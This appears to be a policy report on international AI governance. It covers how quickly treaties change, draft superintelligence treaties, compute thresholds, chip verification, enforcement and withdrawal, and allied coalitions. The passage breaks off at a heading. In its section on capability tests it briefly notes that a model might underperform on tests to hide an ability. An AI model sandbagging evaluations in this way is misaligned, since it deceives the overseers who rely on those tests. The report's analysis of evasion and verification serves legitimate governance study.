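Resolution 1540 of April 2004 did something similar for weapons of mass destruction. It requires states to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. President George W. Bush had proposed such a resolution seven months earlier. The resolution bound states from the day of the vote, but they then had to write the laws. Years later, several had still not sent the Council a first report on what they had done.

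### Novichok: 27 months to update a list

On 4 March 2018, the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Using it as a weapon was already illegal under the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was not on the treaty's lists. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) notes that scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, considered these long-rumoured agents in 2011. At the time, nobody had information that the advisers could verify.

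In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the lists, and Russia asked the director-general to draft a change. But the procedure starts only when a state makes a formal proposal, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands did not make one until 16 October. By then, a second exposure in the nearby town of Amesbury had killed a woman.

The first steps kept to the timetable. The director-general delivered his evaluation after 59 days, and the Executive Council recommended the change on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Russia dissociated itself from that decision but did not block it. Russia had also submitted its own five-part proposal, which the Council rejected in February, largely because OPCW staff found that one part did not meet the criteria for listing.

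On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the first recommendation, and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian proposal. Both questions therefore went to the conference in November. Russia had revised its proposal by then, and on 27 November the parties adopted both texts by consensus. According to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), the changes entered into force on 7 June 2020.

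The change entered into force 826 days, or about 27 months, after the attack. It took 226 days to reach a formal proposal, another 407 to reach a decision, and 193 more to enter into force. Without the objections, it could have taken effect in October 2019, so they delayed it by roughly eight months. National law could add more time. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says the changes entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, although Canada had co-sponsored one of them. Article XV sets a single date for all parties, so the Canadian date probably reflects domestic formalities.

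In August 2020, less than three months after the new lists took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent that was not on them. Kelle explains that the agent's structure combined features of several chemicals the parties had just added. A list of dangerous AI models would have the same weakness, and developers can alter a model much more easily than a chemist can design and make a new nerve agent. Lists work best when a general ban also covers whatever they leave out, as the chemical treaty's purpose test does.

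### Chernobyl: six months to a new treaty

A treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents entered into force 184 days after the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while the fallout spread across Europe. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for the treaty on 21 May. Experts from 62 states met on 21 July and agreed a text by consensus on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October.

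Negotiators were fast partly because they had existing guidelines to work from. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the treaty was based on voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents, which the Soviet Union had helped draft and the IAEA had already published. The treaty also needed only three states' consent to enter into force. Other states could promise to apply it provisionally before they ratified it, and the Soviet republic of Byelorussia did so on the day it signed.

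To reach agreement quickly, states accepted a treaty with a narrow scope. It requires a state to notify others "forthwith", but only if radioactive material may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The Netherlands wanted governments to report any accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference put the proposal off. The treaty does not require states to report nuclear weapons accidents, although the five recognised nuclear powers promised separately to do so. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

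The United States signed the treaty at once but was not bound by it until 20 October 1988, after it had entered into force for other states, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1988). That was about two and a half years after the accident, longer than the whole Novichok process took. The treaty now has 136 parties, as the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records.

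It is also unclear whether the treaty would have produced an earlier warning in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation said that officials had been slow because they did not understand the scale of the accident or expect the contamination to spread beyond the country. Governments would face a similar problem with AI incidents, as the Australian portal breach showed.

### The routes side by side

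| Route | Who decides | How a state can stop or avoid the change | Time in a real case | What it could carry for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed reinterpretation | All parties | Refuse to agree | Two-week conference (biological weapons, 1996) | A statement that an existing ban covers help from AI |
| New protocol | Consensus, in the conventional weapons treaty | Block it or stay out | Almost 4 years from mandate to force (munitions left by wars) | New duties, such as limits on autonomous weapons |
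| Tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | Two thirds of those voting | Object; enough objections stop it for all | Under 3 years from attack to force (ship security) | A test standard for AI on ships |
| Aviation standards | Two thirds of the ICAO council | File a difference | 4 years 8 months from accident to application (aircraft tracking) | A test standard for AI in aircraft |
| Montreal adjustments | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote with two separate majorities | No opt-out | 8 months from decision to force (refrigerants, 2007) | A model for adjusting a computing threshold |
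| Chemical lists | Executive Council, or the conference if a state objects | Objecting delays it | 27 months from attack to force (Novichok) | New chemicals, including ones AI designs |
| Health regulations | World Health Assembly | Reject or enter a reservation | 15 months from adoption to force (2024 package) | Notice of a disease outbreak that AI helped to cause |
| Wassenaar lists | Consensus of 42 states | Block it | Over 11 months from decision to EU law (2025 lists) | A list of controlled chips, software or model weights |
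| Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Only permanent members can veto | 17 days from attack to resolution (terrorist financing) | A duty to keep dangerous models from armed groups |

The times in the table are only a rough guide because they start at different points. Some are measured from an accident or an attack, so they include the time it took to notice the problem and negotiate. The others are measured from a mandate or a decision.

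Developers release frontier models much faster than states change treaties. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that rate, one company would release dozens of models in the time it took to list the Novichok agents. Counting releases exaggerates the difference in speed, though, because many are variants of the same system.

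The speed of treaty change is better compared with changes in AI capability, such as the eight-month jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the American lead over China is around seven months and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre takes about four. A one-year acceptance period is therefore longer than the American lead, and it would give a country that disliked a coming limit on computing time to build a data centre before the limit took effect.

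A well-designed rule would not need to change with every release. A duty to test all models above a certain threshold, for example, would also cover models released later. The threshold and the test would still need updating. An annual update may be enough for a list of chips, because manufacturers need years to develop a new generation, but it would be too slow for a test that models can master in eight months. States would have to let a technical body revise the test between meetings, much as ICAO did with its instructions on batteries.

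### What the fast routes could carry

A test standard is easiest to adopt where a treaty already covers the product. ICAO could set tests for software that helps fly an airliner, and the IMO could do the same for ships. Neither could require OpenAI or Google to test a general-purpose model before releasing it, because their treaties do not deal with such models. If each body wrote its own tests, a developer could face different rules for the same underlying model.

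A list of controlled items would fit the Wassenaar Arrangement, which already covers chips and some software. Members could add model weights if they all agreed. But Wassenaar controls exports, so it could not limit what a company trains or uses in its own country.

The Montreal Protocol is the best model for a limit that has to change over time. Finke discusses an agreement that caps the computing power used for training and raises the cap when certain conditions are met. With an adjustment procedure like the Protocol's, the parties could raise the cap without ratifying the change. The hard part would be agreeing on a treaty with a cap in the first place.

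A short duty to warn affected states of AI incidents would rarely need updating, so it does not depend on a fast amendment procedure. It does need a new treaty, which could borrow wording from the convention adopted after Chernobyl. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents at private companies under a state's jurisdiction and requires contact points that are always available. For AI, negotiators would have to replace the test of radiation crossing a border with something like unauthorised access to foreign systems. Governments could prepare by writing voluntary guidelines now, so that a text is ready if a serious accident makes states willing to adopt it.

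The Security Council could act without a parent treaty. It would most plausibly do so by extending Resolution 1540 to require states to keep non-state groups from obtaining models that could help them build weapons of mass destruction. The United States has said that keeping advanced models away from such groups is one aim of its AI talks with China. The Council is much less likely to limit what the permanent members' own companies and armed forces can build, because any of those members could veto the resolution.

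### Does speed weaken consent?

Fast procedures shift power from parliaments to diplomats and technical experts. A parliament that ratified SOLAS in the 1970s never voted on the port security rules of 2004. A government's failure to object is also weak evidence that it agrees, since a small government may have no one to read the proposal before the deadline. These problems would matter more for rules on AI than for rules on lifeboats, because AI rules could affect free expression, policing and a country's whole economy.

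Supporters can reply that states agreed to the procedure when they joined, and that most of these treaties let them opt out of amendments. The United States successfully opted out of the health amendments even though it had taken part in negotiating them. The drawback is that the amended rules do not bind one of the countries whose participation matters most.

The objection is strongest against the Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members are elected for two years and most countries have no vote. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for Resolution 1540 but questioned whether the Council should legislate for the world. Treaties could sensibly leave lists, tests and reporting forms to fast procedures, and require ratification for new prohibitions or inspection powers. The line will not always be clear, because an apparently technical change, such as lowering a computing threshold,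 could bring hundreds of companies under a rule that had applied to five.

### What happens when a great power objects

Wassenaar's recent record is discouraging for AI controls. In January 2024, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Members could still agree on lasers, cameras and parachutes in 2025, but they are deadlocked on the newest technologies, which AI controls would have to cover.

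American and European officials discussed excluding Russia or carrying on without it, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The founding text has no procedure for expelling a member, and any decision would need Russia's consent. The EU instead began adding items to its own control list once its member states had committed to controlling them. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reported that the first additions included quantum technology, advanced computing circuits and chipmaking equipment.

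For the second group of items, the member states notified the Commission in April 2026 and the controls took effect seven months later, in November, National Law Review reported. The ordinary Wassenaar update that year took longer. However, the controls cover only exports from the EU, and they work best when other suppliers adopt matching ones, as some allies have tried to do with chips.

Majority voting does not fully solve the problem. In October 2025 governments met at the IMO to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions through tacit acceptance. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and the meeting voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The Novichok case ended in agreement because the treaty sends a disputed change to a conference that can vote, which gave Russia a reason to bargain. The other parties accepted a revised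 version of its proposal. Russia also had little to lose, since the decision added chemicals to a list and did not blame anyone for the attack.

The choice of voting rule would be just as difficult for AI. SOLAS gives extra weight to the states with the largest fleets, and an AI treaty could give extra weight to those with the most computing power. But if states with half of the leading AI computing power could block a change, the United States could do so alone, according to estimates cited by the UN's scientific panel. If each state had one vote, countries without frontier developers could outvote the United States and China on rules for American and Chinese companies, so neither would be likely to join.

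## What would a treaty on artificial general intelligence have to contain?

A treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to specify what it limits, when the limits apply, how states check each other's compliance, who makes decisions, what happens after a breach and how a state can leave. No government appears to have published a full draft, but researchers have, and their drafts differ on nearly all of these points.

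In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to NDTV's *"Pause AI": US Senator To Trump, Xi* (2026). US senator Bernie Sanders replied that this was not enough and urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence. The two presidents instead set up a dialogue and an incident channel. On 23 September US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level AI department, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Two weeks earlier the MP Alex Sobel had introduced a British bill that would also require Britain to seek an international ban.

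World leaders at the UN also called for restraint that month. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but added that the situation required practical solutions.

### One treaty or a framework with protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a parent treaty with three broad aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about advanced AI. The first protocol under the treaty would deal with safety. A core group of states could adopt this protocol early, but it would eventually have to cover every country. To speed agreement, the paper suggests leaving most new institutions to the protocols.

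Villalobos and Maas want the parent treaty itself to ban some systems outright and let an institution verify compliance from the start, because protocols can take a long time. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. But the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after its parent treaty, the ozone convention.

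One proposal is for the convention to list the protocols its parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. This would set an agenda but would not oblige the parties to agree. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has obliged its parties to negotiate on disarmament since 1970, but the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads.

A framework suits subjects such as sharing benefits, where states disagree about details and can wait to settle them. It is less suited to a limit on training, because developers would keep training larger models until a later protocol entered into force.

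### What should the treaty limit?

Most of the political proposals would ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing all development would not remove the danger, while a targeted ban would let work on AI for defence and the economy continue. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress.

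Such a ban needs a definition that inspectors can apply before the system exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model above its numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

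This partly answers the objection that states cannot agree on what AGI or superintelligence is, since they would only have to agree on a number. But the treaty would then also ban many models that are nowhere near superintelligence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that would combine limits built into chips, a registry of who owns them, and government restrictions on their export and production. States that agreed to stop large training runs could then do so through the hardware.

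Controls on chips do not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with fewer of them, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how inspectors might check compliance with such a rule. Their task is easier because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently push the frontier forward. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, in which case inspectors would learn much less from interviewing scientists.

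Research limits are probably the hardest part of a treaty for democracies to accept. Governments already keep nuclear weapon designs secret, but people do machine-learning research in universities, hospitals and banks. A method that improves a model for reading medical scans might also improve a general-purpose one.

A treaty like this would also deprive people of some of the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft forgoes useful capabilities and gives up the American lead. They reply that existing models could keep running and that a technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. These allowances protect the benefits people already have much better than those they might get from more capable general models, such as faster discovery of new medicines.

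Cass-Beggs and colleagues would keep more of those future benefits by sorting systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would face no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence under common standards.
- Only an international joint laboratory could build and run systems in the third tier, whose risk is tolerable under tighter control.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until safety methods improved.

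How much benefit a government should give up depends mainly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. A government that believes this has good reason to accept a long delay, while one that thinks the risk is negligible would see the treaty as giving up large benefits for nothing.

### Drawing a line with training compute

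Developers need to know before training starts whether the rules apply. Most treaty designs therefore set their scope by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) multiplied by the number of training tokens (fragments of words). Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

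A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore need about:

6 × 10^12 × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

That is twelve times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It is also 120 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

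The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models are a small share of the total. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Treaty negotiators would have to specify which parameters to count, or two governments could classify the same model differently.

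Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold on computation less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the example.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with the draft's 10^24 |
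|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 12 times | 120 times |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4 times | 40 times |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | under half | 4.4 times |
| 5 | 4.9 × 10^23 | about a twentieth | about half |

An equally capable model would fall below the EU's computation threshold after a little more than two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

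States could lower the limit by the same factor each year, but this would soon affect ordinary users. A limit of 10^24 operations would fall to 10^22 in just over four years. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which were among the leading chips in 2023, can perform that many operations in a week.

Another gap is that a limit on training does not count the computation used to run a model, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If 10,000 copies of a model with 50 billion parameters each write 10 million tokens of reasoning, together they perform 10^22 operations. That would be enough to trigger monitoring if it were training, but the draft's training limits would not apply.

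### What capability tests could add

Testing what a model can do would measure the danger more directly. Finke suggests that a treaty might restrict systems that can replicate themselves without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks of a certain difficulty. To test for self-replication, inspectors could give an agent an isolated network and see whether it can copy itself to another machine and keep running there.

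But a developer has to build a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. A model might also do worse in a test than it could, for example because its developer trained it to hide an ability.

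There is also no agreed set of tests. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but have no common benchmark.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests to adjust the compute limit. If a new model matched the best earlier scores with a third of the computation, an expert panel could lower the limit accordingly. Regulators would need the power to do this quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

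The most workable trigger would probably combine a computation threshold with testing. Developers would have to report training runs above the threshold, and tests at intervals during training would determine whether a run could continue. Testers would have to give the model as much reasoning time and run as many copies as a well-funded user could, or they would miss what it can do with extra computation.

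### How would states catch a cheat?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes three main jobs for inspectors: finding the chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to list every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move them to declared sites. States would update the list every 90 days and report planned chip transfers 14 days ahead. Inspectors would monitor how the declared chips are used and could visit suspicious sites at another party's request, which is known as a challenge inspection.

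A government could still hide some chips. According to the draft's commentary, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, assuming the chips work together without loss of speed. The second column gives the commentary's assessment of how easily states could find each cluster.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Could other states find them? | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
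|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

The strict limit is much harder to verify. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which intelligence agencies might miss, could break a limit of 10^24 operations in less than two weeks but would need years to break one of 10^26. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would allow more dangerous models. The proposal sets the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms, and relies on whistleblowers, purchase records and interviews to find violations that satellites cannot detect.

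Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Under the draft, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve every monitored training run in writing, after checking that its code uses only methods on an approved list. They could not take data away, but they would remember what they had read. OpenAI would probably object to showing its training methods to Chinese officials, as would a Chinese company to showing its own to American officials.

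Technology built into the chips could reduce the need for such visits. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop working without a valid licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions able to resist a capable government. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on people at the site.

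### How far does the nuclear comparison help?

The usual model for AI inspections is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The agency now monitors more than 700 declared facilities.

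In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by giving governments a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb, though many countries also relied on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. South Africa dismantled six completed bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and later let inspectors check its account of the weapons programme.

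The inspectors also failed seriously in Iraq, which belonged to the treaty and accepted regular inspections of its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but each state can decide whether to accept it. An AI treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

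Software is much harder to account for than plutonium because it can be copied, and the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a portable hard drive. South Africa could account for its uranium, but a company cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

Chips are a closer match to nuclear material, but private companies own most of them and use them for ordinary business. The number of chips a developer needs for a given capability also keeps falling. This makes inspection much harder, as it would for nuclear inspectors if the plutonium needed for a bomb fell by two thirds every year.

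The NPT could also survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, a treaty on superintelligence would have to prevent every such case.

The comparison still has uses despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Researchers often use the comparison to explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, or to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas before.

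### Who decides?

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to research that Hatz reviews, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower was vulnerable to the other. China could raise the same objection to a cap on AI training, since the cap would lock in the American lead.

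Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by giving the United States and China equal power. The two countries would be the only initial members of an executive council that would decide by consensus. Each member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the computing limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

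This design addresses the American objection to global bodies better than most, because nobody could outvote the United States. It also lets a quarrel over trade or Taiwan stop the council from acting. Taiwan is a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. However, it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without being a party to the NPT.

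Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process. It would have a council to take political decisions, a scientific commission to assess risks, an agency to set and monitor standards, and an adjudicator to settle disputes. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, would put the United Nations at the centre. Both proposals would give a say to countries that bear the risks of AI without building it. But the United States has rejected UN control of AI, and the countries with the most chips would have little reason to let other countries set limits on them.

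Any of these bodies could concentrate power. The joint laboratory in the four-tier plan would be the only place allowed to build some of the most capable systems, so whoever controlled it would have an enormous advantage. Under the American and Chinese council, two governments would track chips and researchers around the world. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

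The point about the alternative is fair, but it does not make the council safe. A government could, for example, use a register of AI researchers against its critics. The proposed safeguards include narrow powers and transparency. Negotiators could add time limits on surveillance powers and independent courts to hear complaints, although these would do little to restrain a government that ignores its own courts.

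### What follows a breach?

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could use other means to disrupt a project if those fail. Parties would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against projects in countries outside the treaty.

The UN Charter limits this last step, because its obligations override those in other treaties. Bombing a data centre in a country that had not joined the treaty would still require Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Council could not authorise force against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

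The usual legal remedy for a breach also works badly here. Under the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, each of them may suspend its own duties. This makes sense for a missile treaty, since a state can restore the balance by building more missiles. But if the danger is the technology itself, responding to an illegal training run with more training runs would make everyone less safe.

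Some researchers would rely on deterrence instead. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers avoid racing for superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centres. This needs no treaty, but each side must judge correctly what the other is doing. A government that mistook a large scientific simulation for a forbidden training run could start a war.

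Another option is to build enforcement into the hardware. Finke notes proposals in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding the key. This would be fast, and a government that broke the rules could not delay it with a lawsuit. But it would also let the United States and China switch off computers that each other's hospitals and banks depend on. Finke therefore assumes that no such system exists and that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

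Reputation is a weak restraint on a country that expects to gain a decisive advantage. A treaty would restrain such a country better if breaking it also meant losing other benefits. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to markets and to some of AI's benefits depend on compliance, much as the NPT links access to nuclear technology to inspections.

### How can a state leave, and when do the limits end?

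Most arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Under the NPT, it must give three months' notice and explain its reasons.

North Korea showed how little this can achieve. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its plutonium samples did not match its declaration. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and said that only one day of notice remained. Other parties have never agreed on whether it legally left. After it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, the Security Council imposed broad sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

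The inspectors found the discrepancy more than a decade before the test, so the other parties had plenty of warning, but they had no response they were willing to use. Parties to an AI treaty would also have much less time, because a country with 100,000 declared chips could leave the treaty and perform 10^26 operations within two weeks.

Finke recommends letting members leave the treaty on four months' notice, a shorter period than in most of the 86 agreements that an earlier study examined. A country outside the treaty could build a frontier data centre in about the same time, and members would need to be free to respond by then. Finke would drop the exit clause if every country capable of frontier AI joined.

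States also have to decide when the limits end for everyone. Scher and colleagues would keep them, possibly for decades, until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest that signs of this would include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and strong controls on misuse. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

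Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious social disruption. If the parties did not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

When governments disagree, the limits therefore continue under the first design but lapse under the second unless the parties extend them. A fixed-term treaty is easier for a cautious government to sign. But companies would know the end date and could stockpile chips and data for it, so the most dangerous race might begin the day the treaty expired.

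Conditions based on safety would be more accurate but easier to dispute. One possible condition is a period without serious AI incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and that a lack of incidents with restricted models would be little evidence of how safe more powerful ones are. An expert panel could judge the evidence instead, but governments might not accept its view of how much risk is tolerable.

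A treaty could also make leaving less attractive. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches of the NPT that it committed before withdrawing. An AI treaty could go further by keeping a departing state's chips under inspection throughout the notice period and requiring other members to stop selling it new ones. The halt in sales would put pressure on a country that imports its chips. It would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and its effect on China would weaken as the Chinese chip industry grew.

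## What have coalitions of allied democracies tried?

Allied democracies have formed small groups on AI since 2020, partly because global talks are slow and often give their rivals a veto. Most of these groups have held meetings and published principles and reports. A few achieved more because their members changed their own export laws. The clearest case is that of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which jointly restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China. The largest American-led group today is Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. It had 26 signatories by November 2026, and several of them are not democracies.

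### Seven earlier coalitions

| Coalition | Who joined | What they promised | What was binding | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | 15 founders, including the EU and India; 29 members by 2024 | Joint expert work on responsible AI | Nothing | Reports and small projects; merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 |
| AI Partnership for Defense (2020) | 13 countries at first, later 16 | To share advice on ethics, data and training | Nothing | Meetings of defence officials, with few public results |
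| NATO's principles for military AI (2021) | All 30 members at the time | Six principles of responsible use | Nothing new | A review board and work on a certification standard |
| AUKUS, technology part (2021) | Australia, Britain, United States | To develop military technology together, including AI | Changes to each country's export laws | Joint trials and fewer export licences |
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council (2021) | EU, United States | To coordinate on AI, trade and export controls | Nothing | A shared AI glossary and contacts that helped with sanctions on Russia |
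| Joint chip controls (2023) | United States, Netherlands, Japan | To restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines | Each country's export law | Slower progress in Chinese chipmaking |
| Network of AI safety institutes (2024) | Nine countries and the EU | Joint research and testing | Nothing | Joint tests of models and agents |

Governments that joined the Global Partnership on AI had to do very little. Canada and France proposed it in 2018. The first Trump administration held back because it feared the group would slow innovation, but it joined in 2020, arguing that democracies needed to counter China's use of AI. Michael Kratsios, who later rejected global governance of AI at the UN, made that argument publicly. The group's experts wrote reports on subjects such as the future of work, but governments were free to ignore those reports.

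The Pentagon set up the AI Partnership for Defense for officials who had to introduce AI into their armed forces. It brought some NATO members together with countries outside the alliance, such as Japan, South Korea and Israel. Its members have published little, so outsiders can't tell how useful the contacts were.

NATO's members have a treaty duty to defend one another, but their AI principles are only policy. One of the six, "governability", is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO created a review board in 2022 to turn the principles into a standard that armed forces and companies could apply. In 2025 it bought its own version of Maven, the Palantir platform that US forces used in the war with Iran. NATO has said little about how it checked the system against its principles.

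The Trade and Technology Council was a regular meeting of senior American and European officials. It appears not to have met since April 2024. The two sides agreed on definitions of 65 AI terms, but this did not bring their laws closer together. The EU passed its AI Act and the United States passed nothing similar. The council's work on export controls was more useful. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, officials on both sides already knew each other and each other's rules, and they quickly agreed on restrictions on technology exports to Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* recommends that Europe try to show the value of similar cooperation on AI and China, but says this would be harder because EU members disagree about how much of a threat China is.

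AUKUS, the pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but it also covers other technology. In April 2023 the three countries tested AI together on drones and ground vehicles in England, retraining models during flights and exchanging them. Export licences were a serious obstacle to such work, because an engineer in one country could need government permission to share a design with a partner in another. In 2024 all three governments changed their rules to exempt most such trade, which Australia estimated would remove the need for about 900 permits a year. The exemption has legal force, so it is more reliable than a promise to cooperate, but it excludes some sensitive technologies.

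### The joint chip controls

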